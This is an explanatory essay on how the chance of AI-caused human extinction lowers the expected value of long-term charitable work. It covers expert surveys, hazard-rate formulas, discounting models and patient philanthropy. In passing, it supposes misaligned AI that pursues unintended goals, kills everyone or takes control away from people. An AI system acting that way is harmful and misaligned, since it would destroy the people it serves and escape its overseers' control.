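# How far the risk of AI-caused extinction lowers the value of other long-term work

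## What does it mean to discount other work by the chance of extinction?

Most charitable and public projects spend money now for benefits that come later. A vaccinated child gains decades of life, and a cut in carbon emissions mostly helps people who are not yet born. Some researchers think that advanced artificial intelligence could kill everyone within a few decades, in which case some of these benefits would never arrive. An uncertain benefit is usually measured by its expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The extinction discount is the share of a project's expected value that is lost because humanity may go extinct before the benefits arrive. Economists have long applied a very small extinction discount, mainly in work on climate change. Some donors now apply a much larger one because of AI.

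A donor is choosing between two programmes. One gives cash to poor families this year. The other improves primary schools, which raises the pupils' earnings over the next 40 years. If nothing goes wrong, the school programme does more good. But most of the extra earnings would come after year 15, and the donor thinks there is a 20% chance that AI kills everyone before then. How much less is the school programme worth?

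One donor who has reasoned this way is aaboyles, who wrote in *aaboyles's Shortform* on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money. The donor had once thought an AI catastrophe was decades away but now thought it was only years away. The Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets, had been a favourite. A net wears out in about three years, but a child it saves may live for another sixty, so the donor concluded that most of the benefit of bed nets would come after the likely date of the catastrophe. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, now looked better because cash helps immediately.

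### The argument in premises

The reasoning needs four premises.

1. There is some probability, p, that advanced AI kills everyone before a given date.
2. If everyone is dead, benefits due after that date never arrive.
3. The project does nothing to change p.
4. A benefit that may not arrive is worth its full value multiplied by the probability that it does.

Benefits due after the date are therefore worth 1 − p of what they would be worth if survival were certain. Suppose the extra wages from the donor's school programme in year 30 would be worth 100 units. Their expected value is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80 units, so the extinction discount is 20%. The discount is larger if the danger continues past year 15. Wages due in the first few years lose much less, because people will very probably still be alive to earn them.

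At p = 20%, the four premises remove a fifth of the late benefits of other work. People often go further and conclude that misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers never wanted, will destroy us, so nothing is worth doing except preventing it. That conclusion requires either a p close to 1 or a separate comparison between what a dollar achieves in AI safety and what it achieves elsewhere.

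AI undercuts a project if it lowers the project's value, and outweighs the project if work on AI is worth more, whether or not the project has lost value.

The extinction discount is a kind of undercutting, and the case of the donor aaboyles shows that it can occur without outweighing. Fear of AI led aaboyles to switch from bed nets to another anti-poverty charity. The donor did not switch to AI safety because existing projects seemed unlikely to succeed and seemed to have little use for a small donor's money.

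### Other ways in which AI could make a project pointless

AI could also make a project pointless even if everyone survives. It might solve the problem itself, so that malaria disappears whether or not anyone paid for nets. Or it might change the economy and politics so much that the plan no longer works, as when a campaign spends ten years winning over an agency that then loses its power. The extinction discount covers only the chance that everyone dies, so it leaves out both of these possibilities.

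In practice, people tend to combine different reasons for discounting later work. *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* (ScienceMon, 2025), by a biologist who has pledged to donate part of their income to charity, offers two. If superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) arrives soon and goes horribly, the biologist writes, "I won't be around to help anyone in 2040", and if it goes wonderfully, nobody will need the help very badly. For both reasons, the biologist felt pushed to give to global health quickly.

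The reason for the discount may not matter much when deciding when to give, but it matters a great deal when measuring the discount's size. A model in Tristan Cook's *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending decisions* shows why. Cook divided projects into "fast" ones, such as pain relief, whose benefits come immediately, and "slow" ones, such as schooling or animal welfare laws, whose benefits continue for years. In the model, slow projects stop producing benefits once AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever a human mind can) arrives. Cook's footnote says this could be because we are in a world of plenty or because we are all dead.

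One of Cook's examples assumes a 50% chance of AGI by 2040, which halves the expected value of a benefit due just after 2040. If AGI has a 20% chance of killing everyone soon after it arrives, the chance of extinction is 50% × 20%, or 10%. The extinction discount is therefore 10%, and attributing the whole 50% to extinction risk would overstate its effect fivefold. The other 40 points come from the assumption that AI makes the project unnecessary, which a funder could doubt while accepting the extinction risk.

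### From a total probability to a yearly rate

Extinction risk is the probability that every human dies. Existential risk also includes the probability of other permanent, drastic losses of humanity's potential, such as a worldwide dictatorship that never ends. Bed nets would still protect people from malaria under such a dictatorship, so a donor who uses an estimate of existential risk unchanged as an extinction discount will discount too much.

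*Global Extinction and Animal Welfare* (Ng, 2018) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's standard definition of existential risk, which refers to the extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life". If machines killed us and then flourished, they might count as intelligent life that had survived. Ng, an economist, asks whether our replacement by machines with feelings would be an advance. The answer makes no difference to the value of a school programme, because its pupils would be dead either way.

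Two more terms make it possible to compare estimates. The survival probability is the chance that humanity is still alive at a given date. The hazard rate is the chance of extinction in a given year (or century), given survival until then. People usually state AI risk as a total over some period, while economists discount by the year, so one needs a way to convert. If the hazard rate is the same number h every year, the chance of surviving T years is (1 − h) multiplied by itself T times. Setting that equal to 1 − p and solving for h gives

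h = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/T)

A researcher at Giving What We Can, an organisation whose members pledge a share of their income to charity, used this formula to answer a forum user, Phib. The philosopher Toby Ord had put existential risk over the next hundred years at one in six, and Phib had wondered, half seriously, whether the organisation should cut the expected lifetime donations of some of its members by a sixth. A risk of one in six over 100 years is equivalent to about 0.18% a year. At that rate, a donation due 30 years from now loses about 5% of its expected value, and only a donation due in a century loses the full sixth.

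The donor with the school programme has a total that looks similar, 20% against roughly 17%, but packs it into 15 years. That comes to about 1.5% a year, eight times Ord's rate. (Simply dividing 20% by 15 gives 1.33%, which is slightly too low. Each year's risk applies only if humanity got through the years before, and 15 years at 1.33% add up to a total of about 18%.)

The formula assumes the danger is spread evenly over time, which it may not be. This matters little within the 15 years, but estimates for later years can be badly wrong. If the hazard rate stays at 1.5% a year, humanity has a 55% chance of being alive in year 40, when the school programme's benefits end. If the danger is over after year 15, the chance is 80%.

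### What economists did before AI

The argument is older than the worry about AI. In climate policy, the costs come now and many of the benefits come a century or more later, so the estimated value of a policy depends heavily on the discount rate, the percentage by which a benefit loses value for each year of delay. A million dollars due in 200 years is worth about $62,000 today at 1.4% a year and about $58 at 5%.

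Economists usually build the rate from an equation that goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1928:

r = δ + ηg

In the equation r = δ + ηg, r is the discount rate on future consumption. The yearly growth of consumption per person is g, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its worth as people get richer. The term ηg therefore discounts future consumption because our descendants will probably be better off than we are and need the dollar less. The ethical dispute is about δ, the rate at which future wellbeing itself counts for less. One reason to set δ above zero is pure time preference, which means caring less about people's happiness merely because it comes later. Many economists reject that as unfair to future people. Yew-Kwang Ng (2010), in *Consumption tradeoff vs. catastrophes avoidance*, agrees with them but argues that there is still one good reason for a positive δ, which is that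 future people may never exist. Ng (2017), in *Intertemporal Impartial Welfare Maximization*, writes that survival probabilities "operate like discount factors" but have a completely different moral basis. If humanity's survival were guaranteed, the extinction discount would drop to zero, while someone with pure time preference would go on discounting.

Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of the economics of climate change used a δ of 0.1% a year to account for the chance of extinction. Most critics thought this too low. William Nordhaus preferred 1.5% and Martin Weitzman 2%, but their higher figures probably reflect a willingness to discount later welfare simply because it is later, not a higher estimate of extinction risk. Ng argued that 0.1% was "VERY excessive" as an allowance for extinction alone, and that the rate should be below 0.01%. Because the risk compounds, 0.1% a year would leave humanity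 with only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 years and less than one chance in 20,000 of surviving 10,000 years.

| Source of the rate | Hazard rate per year | Alive after 15 years | After 40 years | After 100 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ng's upper limit | 0.01% | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.0% | 90.5% |
| Stern | 0.1% | 98.5% | 96.1% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| Ord's one in six per century | 0.18% | 97.3% | 93.0% | 83.3% | 16.2% |
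| 20% within 15 years | 1.5% | 80.0% | 55.2% | 22.6% | almost 0 |

Every figure in the table supposes that the yearly rate never changes, which is least plausible in the bottom row.

For a project that produces benefits over 40 years, neither Stern's rate nor Ng's makes much difference. Even at Stern's, the last benefits lose only 4% of their value. This is why economists could argue about the extinction term as something that matters for the far future. The donor who fears AI has a rate about 15 times Stern's and at least 150 times what Ng would allow. That rate is higher even than the 1% a year that Ng tried out to show where large values of δ lead. Ng found the resulting chance of extinction within a century, nearly two in three, "ridiculous".

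Whether that counts against the donor depends on the evidence for the low rates. Ng relied mostly on the historical record. A body a kilometre or more across hits the Earth about once in 500,000 years, a vertebrate species lasts about two to four million years on average, and our own species has survived for about half a million. This is good evidence that natural causes will not wipe us out soon, but very weak evidence about a technology that did not exist for any of that time, and Ng did grant that modern technology may have raised the danger. On AI, Ng argued in 2018 that machines were far from being able to improve themselves and would need many centuries to acquire feelings and real motives, if they ever did, so the problem could largely wait. A donor can use the 0.01% rate only by also accepting this forecast from 2018.

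Ng's distinction between projects that reduce the danger of extinction and projects that don't is more durable, and it explains why the argument needs its third premise. The more a bushfire threatens your house, the less sense it makes to spend money on interior decoration, and the more sense it makes to clear the brush around the walls. Schools and bed nets are like decoration because they don't change the chance of fire. Ng argued that we should not treat δ as a fixed number when evaluating work that reduces the danger, because changing δ is the purpose of that work. However, in a later article, *The importance of global extinction in climate change policy* (2016), Ng found that a higher probability of extinction can either raise or lower our willingness to pay for reducing it. A bigger danger leaves more to remove, but it also makes it less certain that anyone will be there to enjoy the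 future the work was meant to save.

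## How likely is AI-caused extinction, and how soon?

The donor with the school programme assumed a 20% chance that AI kills everyone within 15 years. Nobody can measure such a chance, so donors usually rely on experts' estimates, which vary widely. In one 2023 survey, AI researchers' answers to the same question ranged from 0% to 100%. Published estimates also differ in what they cover. Very few give the chance that everyone dies by a particular date, which is the figure required to calculate an extinction discount.

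### What surveys and forecasters have found

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. That is evidence of widespread worry, but it doesn't provide a probability of extinction that a donor could use in an expected value calculation.

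The newest large source of probability estimates is a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's forecasts, from May and June 2026, of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 10% if AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030, and at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030.

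In February 2026, a smaller and more worried group of 59 people who lead or shape work on existential risk and AI safety estimated the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Their median estimate was 25%. This includes risks from every cause, such as nuclear war and pandemics, as well as AI.

The best-known survey is an older one from 2023, in which the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Of these, 1,321 gave a probability for "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, and their median answer was 5%. Other participants answered differently worded versions of the question. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median was 5% for three of the four versions and 10% for the other. The survey replaced a similar one from 2022 with 738 participants, and it remains the usual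 benchmark. For example, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) still used it in November 2026 to represent human experts. However, only about 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part.

Unlike these questions, a 2022 forecasting tournament separated extinction from lesser disasters. It counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left alive.

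| Who answered | When | Outcome | By when | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts on the Forecasting Research Institute panel, if progress is rapid | May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 10% | – |
| The same experts, if progress is slow | May–June 2026 | The same | 2100 | 2% | – |
| 59 leaders in existential risk and AI safety | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | 2100 | 25% | 34% |
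| 1,321 AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment from AI | No date | 5% | 16.2% |
| 29 AI experts in a forecasting tournament | 2022 | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 3% | – |
| 88 superforecasters in the same tournament | 2022 | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 0.38% | – |

The researchers' mean is more than three times their median because a minority gave very high answers. Even without the lowest and highest 5% of answers, the range is 0% to 70%. The mean is the right average for a donor who thinks each researcher is equally likely to be right, because the expected value of a late benefit is then the average of its values under each researcher's estimate. The median doesn't depend on how high the high answers are, which is a reason to prefer it if the donor suspects that many of the people who wrote 90% or 100% didn't think very hard.

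Estimates depend at least as much on who is asked. The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5% to nearly the same question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap partly to self-selection, though the question also differed slightly and AI had advanced a lot in the two years since the survey of researchers. Self-selection also affects the sample of 59 leaders, since few people make a career of preventing a disaster they consider very unlikely.

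Low estimates may be unreliable for a different reason. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to basic AI safety concepts, and that the least worried experts tended to know those concepts least. Technical skill alone is therefore a weak reason to trust someone's estimate, though the finding doesn't show that the least worried experts are wrong.

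### What individual experts believe

Individual experts' estimates span almost the whole range from 0 to 100%. According to *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, has put the probability of doom at 99.99%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that advanced AI could wipe us out, at over 95%, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, at under 0.01%.

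Several well-known people have given estimates in between. In August 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, gave a range of 10% to 20%. In September Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Hubinger's estimate is the most useful of these for an extinction discount because it is about everyone dying and covers a set period, though it is only a minimum.

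Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that Hubinger's number sounds scientific but has no data behind it. Hinton largely agrees, and told CNN that anyone who offers such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". The objection is a good reason not to treat 10% as a measurement, but it doesn't justify leaving the risk out. A donor who counts the pupils' future wages at full value is also guessing, because full value assumes that the chance of extinction is zero. A better response is to try several numbers and see whether the decision changes.

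Estimates from language models don't help much either. Kauk asked 241 models the 2023 survey question. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. This close agreement is weak evidence because the models' training data probably contained the published surveys, and 18% of the explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar authorities. A donor who averages the models' answers with the experts' may be counting the same opinions twice.

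### Extinction, catastrophe and loss of control

In conversation, people often shorten all of these estimates to "p(doom)", the probability of doom. Shendruk defines the term as the probability that AI causes human extinction, while Scribner defines it as the probability of any AI-caused existential catastrophe and notes that some people include the collapse of civilisation. "X-risk" usually stands for existential risk, but the mathematician Tim Gowers uses it only for extinction from AI in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026).

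Some of the most quoted figures are for catastrophe in general, not extinction specifically. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who put the chance that things go "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation as a whole at between 10% and 25%. It also quotes Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, who gave a 20% chance that AI "turns out catastrophic". In 2020, Toby Ord put the risk from AI at one in ten over the next century, but his figure covers every kind of existential catastrophe. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". This is also different from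 extinction, because people could survive losing control of AI.

Basing an extinction discount on a probability that also covers disempowerment or catastrophes short of extinction can make the discount several times too large. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts gave a 12% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, four times their figure for extinction. The superforecasters gave 2.13%, between five and six times their figure for extinction. The 59 leaders' median for extinction or disempowerment was 25%, but one of them put extinction alone below 10% and saw disempowerment as a significant further danger. At that respondent's figure, 100 units of benefits due after the danger would be worth more than 90 units, compared with 75 at the group's median.

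A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity would also destroy some of a project's benefits, perhaps about a tenth. A donor who includes this loss should count only that share of the benefits as lost.

Conditional estimates cause a separate problem. In the 2023 survey, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" long-run result such as extinction, on the assumption that someone builds AI that outperforms humans at every task. A donor who doubts that anyone will build such AI soon has to multiply by the chance that they do. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts answered for two cases, rapid and slow progress, so their numbers need a weighted average. If the donor thinks the two cases are equally likely, the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is

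0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2% = 6%.

If about a quarter of that risk is extinction, as the experts' answers in 2022 suggest, the chance of extinction is about 1.5%. This estimate is rough because it combines the medians of different people in different years. Even so, a donor who used the report's 10% as the chance of extinction would discount late benefits almost seven times too much.

### Why the date matters as much as the probability

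Suppose that a project produces equal benefits in each of the next 40 years, and that there is a 20% chance that everyone dies in year 10. Three quarters of the benefits come after that, so the project loses 15% of its expected value. If the danger comes in year 25 instead, the loss falls to 7.5%. Halving the probability to 10%, with the danger still in year 10, would also reduce the loss to 7.5%.

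People are often careless about the date. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's estimate for "the next decade", which in September 2026 meant until about 2036, but a few lines later describes it as the chance that AI destroys us by 2030. That change more than doubles the risk per year. Nanda's 10% and the 5% from the survey of researchers have no date. Another version of the survey question asked only about the next 100 years, and the mean was 14.4%, compared with 16.2% with no time limit. So the researchers as a group seem to have expected most of the danger within a century, but their answers don't show how early or late in the century they expected it.

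Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. Half of the risk through 2100 therefore comes after 2050, too late to affect most of the benefits of a project that begins today. The risk may look evenly spread partly because the medians combine many forecasts. If some experts expect a few dangerous years around 2035 and others expect them around 2070, the medians can rise slowly even though no expert expects a slow rise.

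When the danger begins depends largely on when AI surpasses human experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' median year was 2047.

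The 59 leaders expected AGI much sooner, with a median year of 2033, even though their definition was in one way stricter. It required AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including physical ones. As before, people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on its dangers.

Some evidence suggests that the expert panel's dates are too late. The panel also forecast AI's progress on a test by METR, an organisation that measures the length of software tasks AI can complete, based on how long they would take a human expert. In April 2026 the best model could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported that a new Anthropic model had reached 3.1 hours. This suggests that the experts had underestimated how fast AI was improving,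 though it doesn't prove that their AGI forecasts are wrong.

People inside the companies have given shorter timelines since then. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that those companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. One signatory, Shengjia Zhao, thought the leading laboratories were "very close" to AI that can exceed the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade (Zeteo, *The AI Apocalypse?*, 2026). Coxon gave no probability, and a second-hand report of colleagues' latest beliefs is weaker evidence than asking them.

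These dates are for the arrival of AGI, not for extinction. AGI could arrive in 2033 and become dangerous only some years later, once companies and armies depend on it, or it might never threaten anyone's life. A donor who finds the leaders' timeline plausible might reasonably expect the danger to peak around 2036, while one who trusts the expert panel would expect much of it to come after 2050.

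### Three risk profiles

No single estimate deserves full trust, so it makes sense to test a decision against several. The three profiles below are illustrations, not forecasts. The low profile falls between the AI experts' and the superforecasters' figures for extinction in the 2022 tournament. The middle profile is twice the minimum that Hubinger and Nanda gave and well above the typical researcher's estimate. It is in the middle of the range of serious opinion but is not an average of it. The high profile is close to the Harvard audience's mean estimate but far below Yudkowsky's figure. Each total covers only the period beside it, so any later risk would have to be added.

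| Profile | Total probability that AI kills everyone | Period of danger |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 2% | Spread evenly over the next 75 years, until about 2100 |
| Middle | 20% | Concentrated about ten years from now, around 2036 |
| High | 50% | Concentrated about five years from now, around 2031 |

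## How much does that probability take off a project's value?

Each of the three profiles gives a probability and a date. To turn a profile into an extinction discount, a donor also needs to know when the project's benefits arrive.

### The basic calculation

Let b be the benefit due in a given year and S the survival probability for that year. The benefit's expected value is b × S, and the expected value of the whole project is the sum over all the years in which it produces benefits:

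expected value = b₁S₁ + b₂S₂ + b₃S₃ + …

If survival were certain, every S would equal 1 and the project would be worth b₁ + b₂ + b₃ + …. The extinction discount is the fraction of this larger sum that disappears when the donor puts in the real survival probabilities. (The benefits themselves should already allow for ordinary setbacks, such as pupils who drop out of school.)

The formula becomes very simple if there is a single danger, which either kills everyone, with probability p, or passes and never returns. S is then 1 in every year before the danger and 1 − p in every year after it, so

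extinction discount = p × the share of benefits due after the danger

That share can't be more than 100%, so no project can lose more than p, even one that produces nothing for a century.

### Three projects and one danger

Suppose the danger comes in year 10. Project A gives out cash, and the recipients get all the benefit within five years. Project B saves a child who would live for another 60 years, and each of those years counts equally. Project C develops a better crop, which farmers grow from year 20 to year 60 with the same gain every year.

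At p = 20%, project A loses nothing. Fifty of project B's 60 years come after the danger, so it loses 20% × 50/60, or about 17%. All of project C's benefits come after the danger, so it loses the full 20%. At p = 90%, the losses are 0%, 75% and 90%. Even then, project B still gives the child 15 more years of life on average, from ten safe years and a one in ten chance of the other 50.

At p = 20%, bed nets for a child like the one in project B keep 83% of their value. Five sixths of the benefit would come after the likely date of a catastrophe, and the expected loss is that share multiplied by the probability of the catastrophe. The donor aaboyles gave up on bed nets because most of their benefit would come after that date, but that benefit is lost only if the catastrophe happens.

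The discount rises in proportion to p, but the effect on a choice between projects rises much faster. For project C to match project A, its value before the discount must be 1/(1 − p) times A's, which is 1.25 times at p = 20%, twice at 50%, ten times at 90% and a hundred times at 99%. Two donors who disagree about whether p is 10% or 20% will therefore usually fund the same projects, while two who disagree about whether it is 90% or 99% may not.

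### What changes if the danger never ends

With a constant hazard rate of 1.5% a year instead of a single danger, project A loses about 3% of its value, project B about 34% and project C about 44%. The donor with the school programme got that rate by spreading a 20% risk over 15 years.

Projects B and C lose at least twice as much value under a constant annual risk as under the single 20% risk, because the constant risk never ends. At 1.5% a year, the chance of extinction by year 60 is 60%. A benefit due in 200 years loses 95% of its value, and the loss approaches 100% for later benefits.

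If the rate is 1.5% for 15 years and then drops to zero, project B loses only 18% of its value and project C 20%. So about half of project B's 34% loss, and more than half of project C's 44% loss, comes from years that the donor's original estimate didn't cover. Anyone who permanently adds AI risk to a yearly discount rate also assumes, often without noticing, that the risk continues at the same rate in those years.

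| Danger | Project A: pays within 5 years | Project B: a child who would live 60 more years | Project C: pays from year 20 to year 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low profile: 2%, spread over 75 years | under 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Middle profile: 20% in year 10 | 0 | 17% | 20% |
| High profile: 50% in year 5 | 0 | 46% | 50% |
| 90% in year 10 | 0 | 75% | 90% |
| 1.5% a year for 15 years, then none | 3% | 18% | 20% |
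| 1.5% a year for ever | 3% | 34% | 44% |

Under the low profile, the discount is so small that a donor could ignore it. Estimates of how much good a charity does are rarely accurate to within 1%. Under the high profile, projects B and C lose about half their value, which is enough to change a close decision but not enough to overturn a large advantage. (Project A escapes under the high profile only because the danger arrives just as its benefits end. If the danger came in year 2, project A would lose 30%.)

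### Cook's model of fast and slow projects

The basic formula values one project at a time. A funder with a large budget also has to decide how much to spend each year and how to divide the money among projects. Cook designed the model of fast and slow projects for these decisions, using optimal control, a branch of mathematics for finding the best course of action over time.

The funder starts with a sum of money, M, which earns interest at the rate r. At each moment the funder spends x_F on fast projects and x_S on slow ones, so the money changes at the rate

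dM/dt = rM − x_F − x_S

Slow projects add to a stock, B, of past work that continues to help, such as animal welfare laws still in force. The stock changes at the rate

dB/dt = c·x_S^α − λB

Here c measures how much good the spending does, and α makes each extra dollar do less than the one before. The wash-out rate, λ, is the share of the stock that stops working each year, for instance because a later government repeals a law. The funder tries to make the following total as large as possible:

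∫ (good from fast spending at time t + B) × P(no AGI by t) dt

This is the basic formula with P(no AGI by t) in place of the survival probability. Cook then adds a term for the chance that the funder gets a year's warning of AGI and spends all the remaining money on fast projects. A further yearly discount covers other existential risks and the possibility that good opportunities run out.

In Cook's main example, the best fast project does five times as much good in its first year as the best slow project, but only a quarter as much in the long run. Money grows by 5% a year, the further discount is 3%, and there is a 50% chance of a warning. AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 and a 75% chance by 2061. When Cook shortened the timeline to 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2040 and changed nothing else, the best plan put more money into fast projects.

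A rough calculation from these numbers shows why. Suppose the slow project does 1 unit of good in its first year. The fast project does 5 units and stops, so the slow one must do 20 in the long run, which implies a wash-out rate of about 5% a year. The 3% discount reduces the 20 units to about 13 before accounting for AGI. A median AGI date of 2040 implies about a 3.7% chance of AGI each year, counting from 2022, when Cook was writing, and reduces the 13 units to about 9. A median of 2030 implies about 8% a year and reduces the 13 units to fewer than 7.

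The slow project's lead over the fast one therefore shrinks from nearly 80% to about 30%. Each extra dollar spent on slow projects does less good than the one before, and at some point the next dollar does more good on a fast project. The funder reaches that point sooner when the lead is smaller.

Only part of this discount comes from extinction, because the model also counts worlds in which AGI makes the work unnecessary. If only extinction counted, and the danger came right after the first year, the chance of extinction would have to be about two in three or more for the slow project's 13 units to fall below the fast project's 5. If the danger came later, the chance would have to be even higher.

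Cook meant the model as an illustration and warned that its results are sensitive to the inputs. The model also assumes that opportunities to do good never get better or worse. One of Cook's practical suggestions doesn't depend on the exact numbers. A funder who hopes to spend everything on fast projects after a warning needs organisations that can use the money within a year, and somebody has to build those in advance.

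Jackson Wagner, a commenter on the post, objected that it "almost seems like parody" for a funder who becomes convinced that AGI is imminent to respond by paying for quick relief, when the funder could try to influence what AGI does to the world. Wagner may well be right that AI work outweighs pain relief, but that doesn't affect Cook's comparison between fast and slow projects. Cook replied "Fair enough" and predicted that the idea would seem less strange as AGI came closer.

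### Saving now to give later

A donor can also invest the money in the stock market and give it away later. Philip Trammell, an economist, has argued that donors who care equally about people in every period should often do this for decades or even centuries, a strategy called patient philanthropy. Growing at 5% a year, $1,000 becomes about $131,500 in a century. The extinction discount applies to a saved donation as it would to a very slow project, because the money does no good until the donor gives it away.

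The donor's own death doesn't have to matter, because trustees can take over, but extinction leaves no trustees and nobody to help. Growiec and Prettner (2025) find a similar difference in *The Paradox of Doom*. In their model of how people value the future, having children can partly or fully make up for the risk of one's own death, but nothing makes up for the risk of human extinction, so that risk always belongs in the discount rate.

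Even so, a risk that sounds enormous may not overturn the case for saving. With a 1% chance of extinction every year, humanity has only a 37% chance of lasting the century, but the fund's expected value is still about $48,000. In a podcast interview by Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020), *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist'*, Trammell agreed that such a risk makes little difference by itself, because it is like lowering the investment return by one percentage point. Trammell suspected that the risk seems decisive because people imagine spending the money to reduce it, which is a different use of the money.

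$48,000 in a century may not do 48 times as much good as $1,000 today, since poor people will probably be richer by then. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* allows for this by assuming that a 10% rise in income adds the same amount of wellbeing whether a person is poor or rich, so a dollar does less good as its recipients get richer. Shares have returned about 5.2% a year after inflation over the last 125 years, while income at the world's 10th percentile has grown by 2.62% a year over the last 35. Waiting therefore increases the good a donation does by about 2.5% a year. A constant hazard rate of 1.5% would reduce that gain to about 1%, and a rate above 2.5% would make it better to give immediately.

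A one-off danger cancels a fixed number of years of a saver's gains, however long the wait. At a gain of 2.5% a year, a 20% chance of extinction cancels nine years of gains and a 50% chance cancels 28. So a donor who accepts the high profile should not plan to wait 15 years, but the same danger would be a weak objection to waiting for a century. This assumes that the money goes on something like cash, which helps immediately. If it goes to project C, nearly all the benefits come after the danger whether the donor gives today or in year 11, so extinction risk is hardly a reason to hurry.

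Trammell has also argued that savers should earn higher interest to make up for the risk. When a listener pointed out that at 1% a year humanity would have less than a 5% chance of lasting 300 years, Trammell replied in the comments on Pablo's forum post *Phil Trammell* (2020) that if the yearly risk of extinction rises by one percentage point, the interest rate should rise by about as much. The Ramsey equation for the interest rate, r = δ + ηg, shows how this could happen. People who may not live to enjoy their savings have less reason to save, which raises δ, the rate at which they discount the future, and borrowers then have to offer more interest. The extra interest roughly offsets the donor's expected loss from extinction.

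The argument works only if other investors also expect the danger. A donor who thinks the hazard rate is 1.5% a year, in a market where everyone else thinks it is close to zero, bears the whole risk and earns no extra return for it. Many donors who worry most about AI are probably in this position, because they believe most people underestimate the danger. Trammell's comment includes a separate exception for spending that would permanently lower the risk.

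Once investment returns compensate savers for the risk of extinction, their remaining advantage comes mainly from other people's impatience. Most people value their own wellbeing less if it comes later, and a donor who doesn't can profit from the difference. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, models patient and impatient funders who support the same cause. In the simplest cases, only the impatient funders spend at first, and only the patient ones spend later. If extinction comes early, the patient funders may lose their whole budget before it has helped anyone.

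Rising costs may be a bigger problem for waiting to give than extinction is. Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, compares giving $10 billion to health charities now with investing it for 100 years at 7%. At $5,500 a life, the money would save about 1.8 million lives today. In a century the fund would hold $8.68 trillion, but if the poorest countries were by then as rich as the United States is now, saving a life might cost $7.5 million, and the fund would save only 1.16 million. A 20% chance of extinction would lower that to about 930,000. Trammell replied that the case for patience requires only that giving would do more good at some later date, not specifically in 100 years.

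### Could money be worth more after AI arrives?

The calculations so far use ordinary investment returns, which AI could change. Trammell thought in 2020 that advanced AI might raise returns, create better ways to use money and help foundations stay faithful to their founders' aims for much longer. But Trammell accepted that if AI is about to transform the world, there is a "very important and fleeting opportunity" to spend now. If the transformation is more than a decade or so away, Trammell considered it ambiguous whether to spend now or later.

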